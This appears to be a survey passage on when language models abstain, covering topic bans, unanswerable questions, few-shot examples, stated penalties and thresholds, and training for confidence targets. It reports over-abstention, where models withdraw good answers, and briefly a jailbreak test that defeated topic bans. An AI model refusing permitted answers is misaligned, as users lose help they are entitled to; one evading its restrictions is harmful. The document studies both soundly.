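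A model might fail to abstain on a subtopic because it can't identify the subtopic as part of the banned topic. Vasisht and colleagues tested this by asking the models whether each subtopic was an instance or type of its parent topic. Wrong answers could explain at most about 35% of the missed abstentions. In the remaining cases, the models answered that question correctly but still didn't abstain.

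Examples made the ban harder to get around in a small test on Llama 3.1 with 30 topics. Vasisht and colleagues rewrote the questions using ten known jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to defeat a model's restrictions, and took the worst result for each method. Abstention fell from 97% to 23% with the instruction alone, but only to 67% with examples. With steering and fine-tuning, it fell almost to zero.

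Declining a named topic is a different skill from declining for lack of knowledge. In SELECT, the prompt states the criterion and the examples only illustrate it. An operator can't spell out the criterion this way for gaps in knowledge, because nobody has a list of the facts a model doesn't know. For unanswerable questions, an operator can name the type of fault, such as a missing detail, but the model still has to find it in the question. In both cases, the examples have to convey much more of the criterion.

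### Recognising unanswerable questions

Yin and colleagues tested whether examples in the prompt help models with unanswerable questions. Their dataset, SelfAware, has 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and 2,337 answerable ones from existing collections. The unanswerable questions include open scientific questions, speculation about the future, matters of taste, philosophical puzzles and sums with missing numbers.

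Yin and colleagues gave models each question in three ways. The direct prompt contained only the question. The instruction prompt added that "The answer is unknown" is an appropriate reply to an unanswerable question. The example prompt contained the six worked examples described above. For a score they used F1, which combines abstention precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

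Both the instruction and the examples raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models and their instruction-tuned successors. Yin and colleagues report that examples improved the score of davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, by 27.96% over the direct prompt. The gap between davinci and its instruction-tuned successors was wide with the instruction prompt, but examples nearly closed it. This fits with base models being better at continuing a pattern than at following instructions.

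It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the wording of the replies. Yin and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it closely matched any of 16 reference sentences in meaning. One of the 16 is "The answer is unknown", and every example that shows a question being declined ends with nearly those words. A model that signaled uncertainty in other words under the direct prompt could therefore score higher with the examples just by adopting that phrase. In a check on 100 replies, the detector missed 15% of those that a person had marked as uncertain.

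The instruction prompt contains the same phrase, so the phrase's presence alone can't explain davinci's gain over that prompt. The gain could still be due to form if davinci ignores a phrase in an instruction but copies it from an example.

The examples may also have conveyed a criterion for abstaining, but perhaps a shallow one. The unanswerable examples are about extraterrestrial civilisations, nuclear war in 2050 and the number of buses, and are typical of the unanswerable questions in the dataset. Yin and colleagues picked answerable questions that were close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but the two groups still differ in character. One answerable example is which country has Gjetost as its national cheese, while an unanswerable question in the dataset is whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deep sea. A model can often tell these apart without assessing its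 own knowledge.

SelfAware also penalises a model for abstaining when it doesn't know the answer to a question labelled answerable. The labels assume that a model can answer anything covered by Wikipedia, but GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly in this test, and one of the older models only 10.61%.

### The number of examples

Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Task Performance*, tested how abstention changes as more examples are added to the prompt. They used models that take images as well as text and asked them questions about photographs. About 22% of the questions had nothing to do with the image, and the model was supposed to answer those with "doesnotapply". The main experiments gave no instruction to abstain, so a model could learn the keyword only from the examples.

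The table gives F1 scores for abstention. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Shukor and colleagues added an instruction to reply "doesnotapply" when the question was irrelevant or the model didn't know the answer. For the scores with no examples, the prompt still contained two sample questions and answers, but without their images.

| Examples | IDEFICS-9B | OpenFlamingo v1 9B | OpenFlamingo v1 9B with instruction |
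|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9 | 25.6 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 38.3 |
| 8 | 47.5 | 43.9 | 48.3 |
| 16 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| 32 | 67.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 |

The lower scores in the table are very poor. A model that replied "doesnotapply" to every question would have 22% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 36. With four examples and no instruction, both models scored below that.

Much of the early improvement could come from the keyword appearing in the prompt at all. Shukor and colleagues drew the examples at random, so a short prompt might contain no absurd question and never show the model the keyword it was supposed to answer with. If each example has a 22% chance of being absurd, the probability that none of n examples is absurd is 0.78ⁿ, which is 37% for four examples, 14% for eight and 2% for 16.

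That can't explain the rest of the improvement. Between 16 and 32 examples, nearly every prompt contained the keyword and the expected share of absurd questions stayed at 22%, yet IDEFICS-9B's score still rose by 7 points. Adding the instruction raised the score by about 7 points when there were few examples but not when there were 16 or more, so by then the examples had supplied whatever the instruction could. With the instruction alone, the model scored only 32.2, about half its score with 32 examples. This is the best evidence here that examples can convey a criterion, although whether a question has anything to do with the photograph is an easy one.

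After the model answered, Shukor and colleagues also tried asking it in a second prompt whether the question could be answered from the image. This prompt had its own set of examples, answered yes or no. If the model answered no, they replaced its original answer with "doesnotapply". This raised IDEFICS-9B's score from 32.0 to 43.2 with four examples at each step, but by only about one point with 32 examples at each step.

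More examples didn't make these models more careful in general. When the number of examples rose from four to 32, OpenFlamingo v2 9B's abstention score on the absurd questions rose from 28.3 to 56.4, but it also more often mentioned objects that weren't in the photographs it was describing. The models are small and old by current standards, so the numbers may not carry over to newer ones.

### Balance and order

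The temporal study *When Silence Is Golden* changed the balance of the examples while supplying the form of an abstention throughout. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to answer questions about who did what at a given time, using a long document that sometimes didn't contain the answer. All four prompts ended with the instruction to print "No Answer" if the question had no correct answer. They differed in the examples that came before it:

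- The vanilla prompt had no examples.
- The positive prompt had one answered question, about the football team George Moorhouse played for from 1921 to 1923.
- The negative prompt had one declined question, about where Josep Rull was in detention from June 2019 to June 2020.
- The contrastive prompt had both, with the declined question second.

The negative prompt increased correct and incorrect abstentions alike. The contrastive prompt performed almost the same as the positive one, so the declined question had little effect when an answered question accompanied it. These results are consistent with a model that responds to the balance of answered and declined examples.

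Copying the frequency of abstention in the examples doesn't fully explain the results, however. On the easier half of the questions, the model abstained more with the positive prompt, whose only example was an answer, than with the vanilla prompt. Because the test used one small model and one example of each type, the cause could be almost anything about the two example questions.

Sinha and McDonald ran a larger test with 13 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered questions about radiology reports by quoting the relevant passage or marking the question as unanswerable. Physicians had written the questions from the referral, without seeing the report, so a quarter of the 614 questions had no answer in the report. In every condition, the instructions explained how to mark a question as unanswerable, so the models didn't need examples to learn the format.

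Sinha and McDonald added the examples one at a time. The first two were answerable questions, and the third was unanswerable. It asked about gallbladder stones, but the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient who no longer had a gallbladder. When they added this third example, over-abstention rose in 12 of the 13 models, from 10.5% to 14.2% on average. Abstention recall also rose, but only from 82.9% to 85.7%. On these averages, d′ goes from 2.2 to 2.1, so the example made the models more likely to abstain but no better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

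Sinha and McDonald also checked which answers the models withdrew. An example that taught a good criterion for abstaining should mainly lead models to withdraw bad answers. Across the 13 models, the third example led to 272 new abstentions on answerable questions, and about three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had been good (they largely matched the physicians' answers). The withdrawn answers were about as good on average as the ones the models kept. The models gave up almost three good answers for each false answer they avoided. One model, Llama 4 Scout, accounted for 34 of the net 55 false answers avoided.

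In another experiment on the same questions, Sinha and McDonald got a better tradeoff between false answers and over-abstention without using examples. They kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. This cut false answers by 4 percentage points and raised over-abstention by only 1 point. It requires running 13 models for every question, so it isn't a practical replacement for an example in the prompt, but it shows that the models' decisions about when to abstain could be improved.

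The only unanswerable example always came third and last, so its effect might be due to its position or to the number of examples. Number alone seems an unlikely cause, because over-abstention had not risen after the first two. Position is harder to rule out, because earlier studies of other tasks, which Sinha and McDonald cite, found that the order of the examples and the balance of the replies both affect a model's behavior. The contrastive prompt in *When Silence Is Golden* also put its declined question last, while Yin and colleagues ended their prompt with two answered questions. None of these studies reversed the order.

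Research on prompts more generally has also found that a model's readiness to abstain is easier to change than its judgement about when to do so. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used four system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, to make models more or less willing to answer short factual questions. They then asked for an answer to each question the model had declined, and estimated the correlation between its tendency to refuse a question and its tendency to get it wrong, which they call the Refusal Index. Across five models, the refusal rate changed by an average of 0.98 between the most and least cautious prompts, on a normalised scale, while the index changed by only 0.07. The average change in the index is small partly because rises and falls cancel out. The index rose by 0.42 for Gemma 3 12B, so a prompt can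 sometimes improve judgement.

Operators can't rely on a general rule for how many examples to include. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, varied the choice, number and order of examples together, on tasks other than abstention. They found that the best number for one set or order of examples isn't always the best for another. Whether one example works better than none depends heavily on the example chosen. Sinha and McDonald therefore propose repeating their test with several unanswerable examples, ranging from questions on subjects the report never mentions to near misses like the gallbladder question. They would compare each set with an equal number of answerable examples.

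## What happens when the prompt states the cost of a wrong answer?

A prompt can also give the model a scoring rule, for example that a wrong answer loses three points and an abstention scores zero. Earlier versions of the SAT, an American university entrance test, also deducted points for wrong answers and explained this in the instructions. If models followed such rules, an operator could adjust how cautious they are by changing only the penalty, setting it low for a pub quiz and high for medical advice.

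Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that ordinary tests state the penalty for a wrong answer. They argue that models guess partly because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess that is very unlikely to be right raises the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

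*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5 mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

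### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

Kalai and colleagues set L to t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which the model should answer. Substituting this into the formula gives

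p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the result is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Abstaining scores zero, so answering has the higher expected score only when p is above this threshold. The table shows this calculation for a model with a 60% or an 80% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty t/(1 − t) | Average score for answering at 60% | Average score for answering at 80% |
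|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. With that penalty, answering would be worthwhile above 67% confidence rather than 75%. The 2026 version has the correct value, 3.

The same incentive can take the form of a reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. As before, answering scores better than abstaining when p is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their experiment because they think it is simpler to understand.

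To follow either version, a model needs a way to abstain and a usable estimate of p. It has to compare that estimate with t but doesn't have to report it. Anyone can test its behaviour from outside by changing t and checking whether the accuracy of its answers stays at or above t.

### Do models respond to the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores when one point was deducted for each error. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini from 0.43 to 0.46. Some of this improvement may come from the models being told they could abstain, because the prompt without the rule didn't mention abstaining.

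The models abstained too little even when the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

A second test found that models barely responded to the size of the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, penalties between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). The prompt stated the points for each outcome and asked for an answer with a numerical confidence. It didn't state the confidence below which a model should abstain, so the model had to work that out from the penalty.

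Abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. Wang and colleagues then added a reminder to abstain if the stated confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference either.

They measured the loss from these decisions as regret, the points a model gives up by its own estimate. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, so the threshold for answering is 90%, and a model answers with a stated confidence of 70%. Its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, while abstaining would have scored 0, so its regret is 2 points. Dividing regret by 1 plus the penalty makes results comparable across penalties. In this example it gives 0.2, the difference between 90% and 70%.

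The table shows average scores on HLE for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are again divided by 1 plus the penalty, and always abstaining would score 0. For the last column, Wang and colleagues applied the rule themselves by discarding each answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

| Model | Stated confidence | Regret | Score | Score with the rule applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
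| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |

GPT-4.1 mini has the lowest regret in the table and the worst score. Regret only compares a model's decisions with its own stated confidence, so a wrongly confident model can have little regret while losing points on nearly every question. By contrast, GPT-5 nano kept answering even though its stated confidence was almost always low enough that it should have abstained.

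Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The failure to act is well supported. The evidence that models can estimate their uncertainty is weaker on HLE, where their stated confidence was much too high and even the corrected scores were no better than the score for abstaining on every question. The evidence is stronger on GPQA, where applying the rule afterwards raised GPT-5 mini's average score across all penalties from 0.252 to 0.320, well above the score for abstaining on every question.

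A flat abstention rate also isn't always a mistake. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 99% on GSM8K and was right nearly as often, so it had little reason to abstain on most of those problems, even at high penalties. On HLE, its average confidence of 89% would justify answering until the penalty reached about 8. Gemini was overconfident on HLE, but at low penalties its decisions were mostly consistent with its reported confidence.

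### Does confidence drive abstention?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases.

In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it picked. They had adjusted these probabilities, using 1,000 other questions, to match how often the model was right.

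The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones far better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

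GPT-4o's decisions about when to answer were still not very good. It answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase but only 30.0% in this one, so it lost more than half of its correct answers. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only to 69.1%.

In the third phase, the researchers used activation steering on Gemma. They computed the difference between Gemma's internal activations on questions where it was confident and questions where it wasn't, then added that difference while it answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

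This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option, so the difference they added could also contain a tendency to pick that option. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given confidence.

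In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100% and told the model to choose an answer, silently rate the probability that it was right, and give the answer only if the rating was above the threshold. Otherwise, the model was to reply "5", which meant asking a more knowledgeable model for advice. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold affected abstention about as much as the model's own confidence did.

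GPT-4o responded to the number without obeying it. The researchers' fitted model implies that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 98

with both in percent. For a model that followed the instruction exactly, the two would be equal. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time with a threshold of only 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a random pick from four options is right 25% of the time, so a model obeying that threshold should almost never abstain.

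This prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At the 100% threshold, the model should abstain every time, because no answer can be more than 100% likely to be right. Even so, only 13 of the 20 paraphrases brought Gemma's abstention rate above 80%.

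For the main experiment, the researchers used the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention at that threshold. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The results are therefore better evidence of how confidence affects abstention once a prompt has got a model to abstain than of how often a prompt will do so.

### Why do the results disagree?

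The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether the number in the prompt changes how often a model abstains, while most of the evidence in *Causal Evidence* is about which questions a model abstains on. A model could abstain on the questions where its confidence is lowest and still ignore the stated penalty. This difference doesn't explain why GPT-4o responded to the threshold when Wang and colleagues' ten models barely responded to the penalty.

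The arithmetic may explain this. A model can compare a 90% threshold directly with its confidence, but it first has to convert a penalty of 9 into a threshold. The models in Wang and colleagues' test could surely do the conversion, since most of them solved nearly all the GSM8K problems, but the prompt didn't include an instruction to do it.

Moon's experiments on small open models count against this explanation. At the 75% threshold, the models abstained on 24% of the questions when the prompt stated the penalty in points, and on 20% when it stated the threshold and a reward for abstaining. The models therefore didn't abstain more when they no longer had to convert the penalty into a threshold. Changing the threshold also had little effect on abstention. The next table shows the average abstention rate of the 12 main models, with and without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with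 'I abstain'".

| Stated threshold | Rule only | Rule plus the reply line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The reply line greatly changed how often models abstained, while the threshold had almost no effect. With the line, abstention had little room to rise, but even without it, when there was plenty of room, abstention fell slightly as the threshold rose. Individual decisions were also sometimes inconsistent. On average, for 13.5% of the questions, a model abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which would never happen if it followed the rule with a fixed estimate of p.

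Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, that probability and the threshold, and the model had to choose whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers. So these models have trouble even comparing two numbers when the prompt also contains a question and an answer.

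Being able to compare the numbers isn't enough either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test with its own answers, but when it had to judge its answers itself, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 points, even with the reply line.

The wording of the two prompts is a more promising explanation. Wang and colleagues told the model to "Provide your best answer in your own words", which sounds like an order to answer, and they kept that sentence in the version with the reminder. The prompt in *Causal Evidence* laid out the decision step by step and made abstaining an ordinary numbered choice that led to expert advice. Wording could matter a lot for GPT-5 mini, which was among the models that hardly abstained in Wang and colleagues' test, whatever the penalty. In Zong and colleagues' test, permission to say "I don't know" was enough to make it abstain on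 most questions. The two tests also used different questions, so wording may not account for all of the difference.

Earlier work that Moon cites also suggests that splitting the decision into steps helps. Wu and colleagues found that leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for a wrong answer grew, though not as many as they should have. The models decided better whether to answer when the prompt had them answer, estimate their confidence and work out the expected score in separate steps.

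The multiple-choice format alone can't be the explanation, because GPQA is multiple-choice and abstention stayed flat there as well. The choice of models probably matters. Moon tested four small models with the same style of rule as Kalai and colleagues, using questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. None of them abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas Kalai and colleagues' four much stronger models did. But model strength can't fully explain the results, since Wang and colleagues' list includes several strong models.

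*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) offers a prompt that avoids some of these problems. The prompt gives the model the exact words for abstaining, states the points for each outcome and tells it to maximise its expected reward. The paper tested versions of this prompt on 11 leading models, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. According to Moon, stated penalties had only a partial effect on abstention in these tests too.

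Differences in wording and model probably account for most of the disagreement, and arithmetic for little of it. To settle this, researchers would have to give the same models the same questions with both prompts, then change one part of the prompt at a time: whether it states a penalty or a threshold, whether it includes the phrase "best answer", and whether it asks for free text or a numbered option.

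### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model ignores the threshold, the operator can apply it instead by estimating the probability that each answer is right and discarding answers whose probability is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers kept, regardless of how the model interprets it.

Moon tested this by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct and recording the probability it assigned to "yes". These probabilities first had to be adjusted using questions with known answers. The table compares this method with the prompt that included the reply line.

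| Threshold | Answered, prompt only | Accuracy of those answers | Answered, outside threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the prompt made the models far too cautious. The outside threshold let through about six times as many answers, and although more of them were wrong, all 12 models scored higher. At 0.75, the scores did not clearly differ. When the two methods gave equal numbers of answers, Moon found no clear difference in accuracy. The outside threshold's advantage at 0.5 therefore probably comes from letting through a more suitable number of answers, not from selecting them better.

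The adjustment also has to suit the questions. Moon made the adjustment using TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and then applied it to PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts. At the 0.75 threshold, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if they had abstained on all of them.

### Training models to obey the number

Developers can also build the scoring rule into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If abstentions score 0 and wrong answers lose points, the model should learn to abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

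Training with a single fixed penalty can easily lead to too little abstention or too much. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the model started out 70.1% accurate on problems with numerical answers, which makes the break-even penalty 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. With a penalty 25% above this, the trained model still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy quickly improved enough to make answering worthwhile. With a penalty four times the break-even value, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

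*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found a similar lack of control in TruthRL, an existing method for training models to abstain. The researchers retrained models with three different rewards for abstaining. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points.

A more ambitious approach states a threshold t in the prompt and varies it during training, so that one model learns to follow any threshold. Wu and colleagues tried this with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, but their model's error rate barely changed with t. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a detail of the training method.

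That method samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose half the replies in a group are right and half are wrong. At t = 0.5, they score 1 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted scores are 1 and −1. At t = 0.9, they score 1 and −9. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted scores are again 1 and −1, and the larger penalty doesn't train the model to behave differently. The size of the penalty cancels out in the same way in any group with only two different scores, and most groups had only one or two.

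He and colleagues left out the division. That preserved the effect of the threshold, but the penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99, so questions with high thresholds could dominate training. They therefore multiplied every score by (1 − t)ᵇ. This doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining, because it shrinks gains and losses by the same factor. They started with b = 0, which keeps the full penalty, and gradually raised b to 1, where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

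*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the b = 1 version of the rule for both training and evaluation. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer adds 0.15 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.85, so an answer with probability p of being right adds p − 0.85 on average. In He and colleagues' own tests, keeping b at 1 throughout left the model unable to distinguish thresholds, and keeping it at 0 made the abstention rate swing sharply during training.

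With the gradual change, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned to respond to the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. This response was much clearer than any that prompts had produced in small models, although 81% is still below the 90% requested. When told to answer everything, the model was about as accurate as one given ordinary training.

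The improvement depended heavily on the type of question. The next table shows results for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. The shortfall is the number of percentage points by which the accuracy of the answers fell below the threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. It counts as zero at any threshold the model met. The largest possible shortfall is 45.

| Benchmark | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, threshold training |
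|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 27.3% | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 47.1% | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist knowledge) | 20.0% | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8.3% | 37.2 | 36.8 |

On competition maths, the trained model met every threshold. He and colleagues also tested it on two years of AIME problems, raising the threshold in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95, which is above the highest value used in training. The model's abstention rate rose steadily across the whole range. At low thresholds, it discarded many wrong answers and almost no right ones.

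The training helped far less on obscure facts. The model lost fewer points on SimpleQA Verified than before because it abstained more, but the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate. Training had made it more willing to abstain on these questions without improving its judgement of when to do so. He and colleagues suggest that a threshold can do less to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model lacks the facts.

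Moon's training experiment shows how narrow such learning can be. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples, instead of by reinforcement learning, with only two stated thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Another copy, trained with four thresholds, answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, so its answer rate correctly fell as the threshold rose. But when asked to reply in a few words, this copy still answered 93% of the questions at 0.75. The same request had undone the earlier training. The model trained by He and colleagues may have coped with thresholds it hadn't seen partly because its training covered the whole range from 0 to 0.9.

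It is less clear whether training a model to respond to thresholds works better than applying a threshold outside the model. He et al. compared their method, which trains a model on thresholds, with one that trains a model to report its confidence and leaves the decision to an outside rule. When the two models answered the same number of questions, their error rates were similar. The threshold-trained model could be made more cautious, and it allowed finer control because the other model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1.

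*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* questions whether models need to learn abstention at all. It compares TruthRL with an external confidence threshold applied to the same original models, matching the number of questions answered. When the threshold used a good confidence estimate, about 84% of the questions declined under either approach were ones the original model had got wrong. TruthRL made fewer errors only because its training had also improved its answers.

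They therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then applied a confidence threshold outside the model. When they estimated confidence from the numbers inside the model, this approach had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. The operator could also change the threshold at any time, but the approach requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Someone who can only write the prompt has neither, so they can only state a threshold in the prompt, which is useful only if the developer has trained the model to follow it.

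## How well does prompting work when the answer comes from a fixed list?

In a fixed-answer task with an abstention option, abstaining is one more answer the model can choose. The model picks whichever answer seems to fit best, so it abstains only if "Unknown" seems to fit better than every other answer, including wrong ones written to look plausible.

Abstention options make different claims depending on their wording. "I don't know" is about the model, "None of the above" is about the list, and "Cannot be determined" is about the information in the question. If a model works out that a sum is 12 and 12 isn't on the list, "None of the above" is true and the other two are false. Abstain-QA combined "I don't know" and "None of the above" into a single option, so its results can't be used to distinguish between them.

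Tests that offer "None of the above" and "I don't know" as separate options suggest that models choose the first more readily. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) left the correct class out of 30% of its multiple-choice questions. Most models guessed on these. Some chose "None of the above", but they almost never chose "I don't know".

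*SATA-BENCH* (2025) used questions with several right answers, and its method had models select options until they chose one that meant stop. Three small models were more likely to select slightly too many options when the stopping option read "I don't know" instead of "None of the above". The paper attributes this to the models favoring wrong answers over saying they don't know. Another possible explanation is that "I don't know" is the wrong label for a model that has found all the right answers.

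Listing "none of these" as an answer option works better than mentioning it in the instructions. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) deleted the right answer from two in every five questions about long passages. One version of the test listed "none of these" as an option for every question, while the other allowed the reply "none" only in the instructions. The eleven models answered without reasoning first, and the table shows results for five of them.

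| Model | Wrong answers when the right one is missing, instruction only | The same, printed option | Abstention when the right answer is listed, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.0% | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.0% | 38.0% | 26.8% |

All eleven models gave fewer wrong answers with the printed option. The improvement was largest for models that had mostly ignored the instruction, such as Qwen2.5-7B. With the option, that model also abstained on more than a quarter of the questions whose right answer was on the list, so some of its improvement may come from abstaining more often rather than from better distinguishing when to abstain.

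### Labels for uncertain cases

People who use models to sort text often want a third category for doubtful items. In a systematic review, for example, researchers screen thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. *Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Supplementation in Multiple Sclerosis Management* describes a review in which GPT-5.5 labelled each record "Include", "Uncertain" or "Exclude", using "Uncertain" for records with too little information to decide. People then assessed the records labelled "Include" or "Uncertain" and also checked every exclusion.

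*Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* plans a similar three-way split but relies on the labels more. A person will screen every uncertain record but audit at most 10% of the records that the model marks as irrelevant. If the model marks a relevant study as irrelevant instead of uncertain, nobody may ever see it. The "uncertain" label is therefore a safeguard against missing studies in this design, whereas in the first one it mainly sorted the work.

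*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) uses a language model to check a text classifier's predictions. The model chooses among the five most likely classes, and the paper recommends making "unk", a refusal to classify, one of the five. The paper warns that it is hard to tell from generated text where the zone of refusal begins. With only a label, the operator has no score for adjusting how often the model refuses.

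Models are much more likely to notice that no choice on a list is correct when the choices look obviously wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists and added "None of the above". Models picked "None of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when the other choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. When the lists kept their original wrong choices, models picked it 79% to 88% of the time for HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% of the time for lists based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

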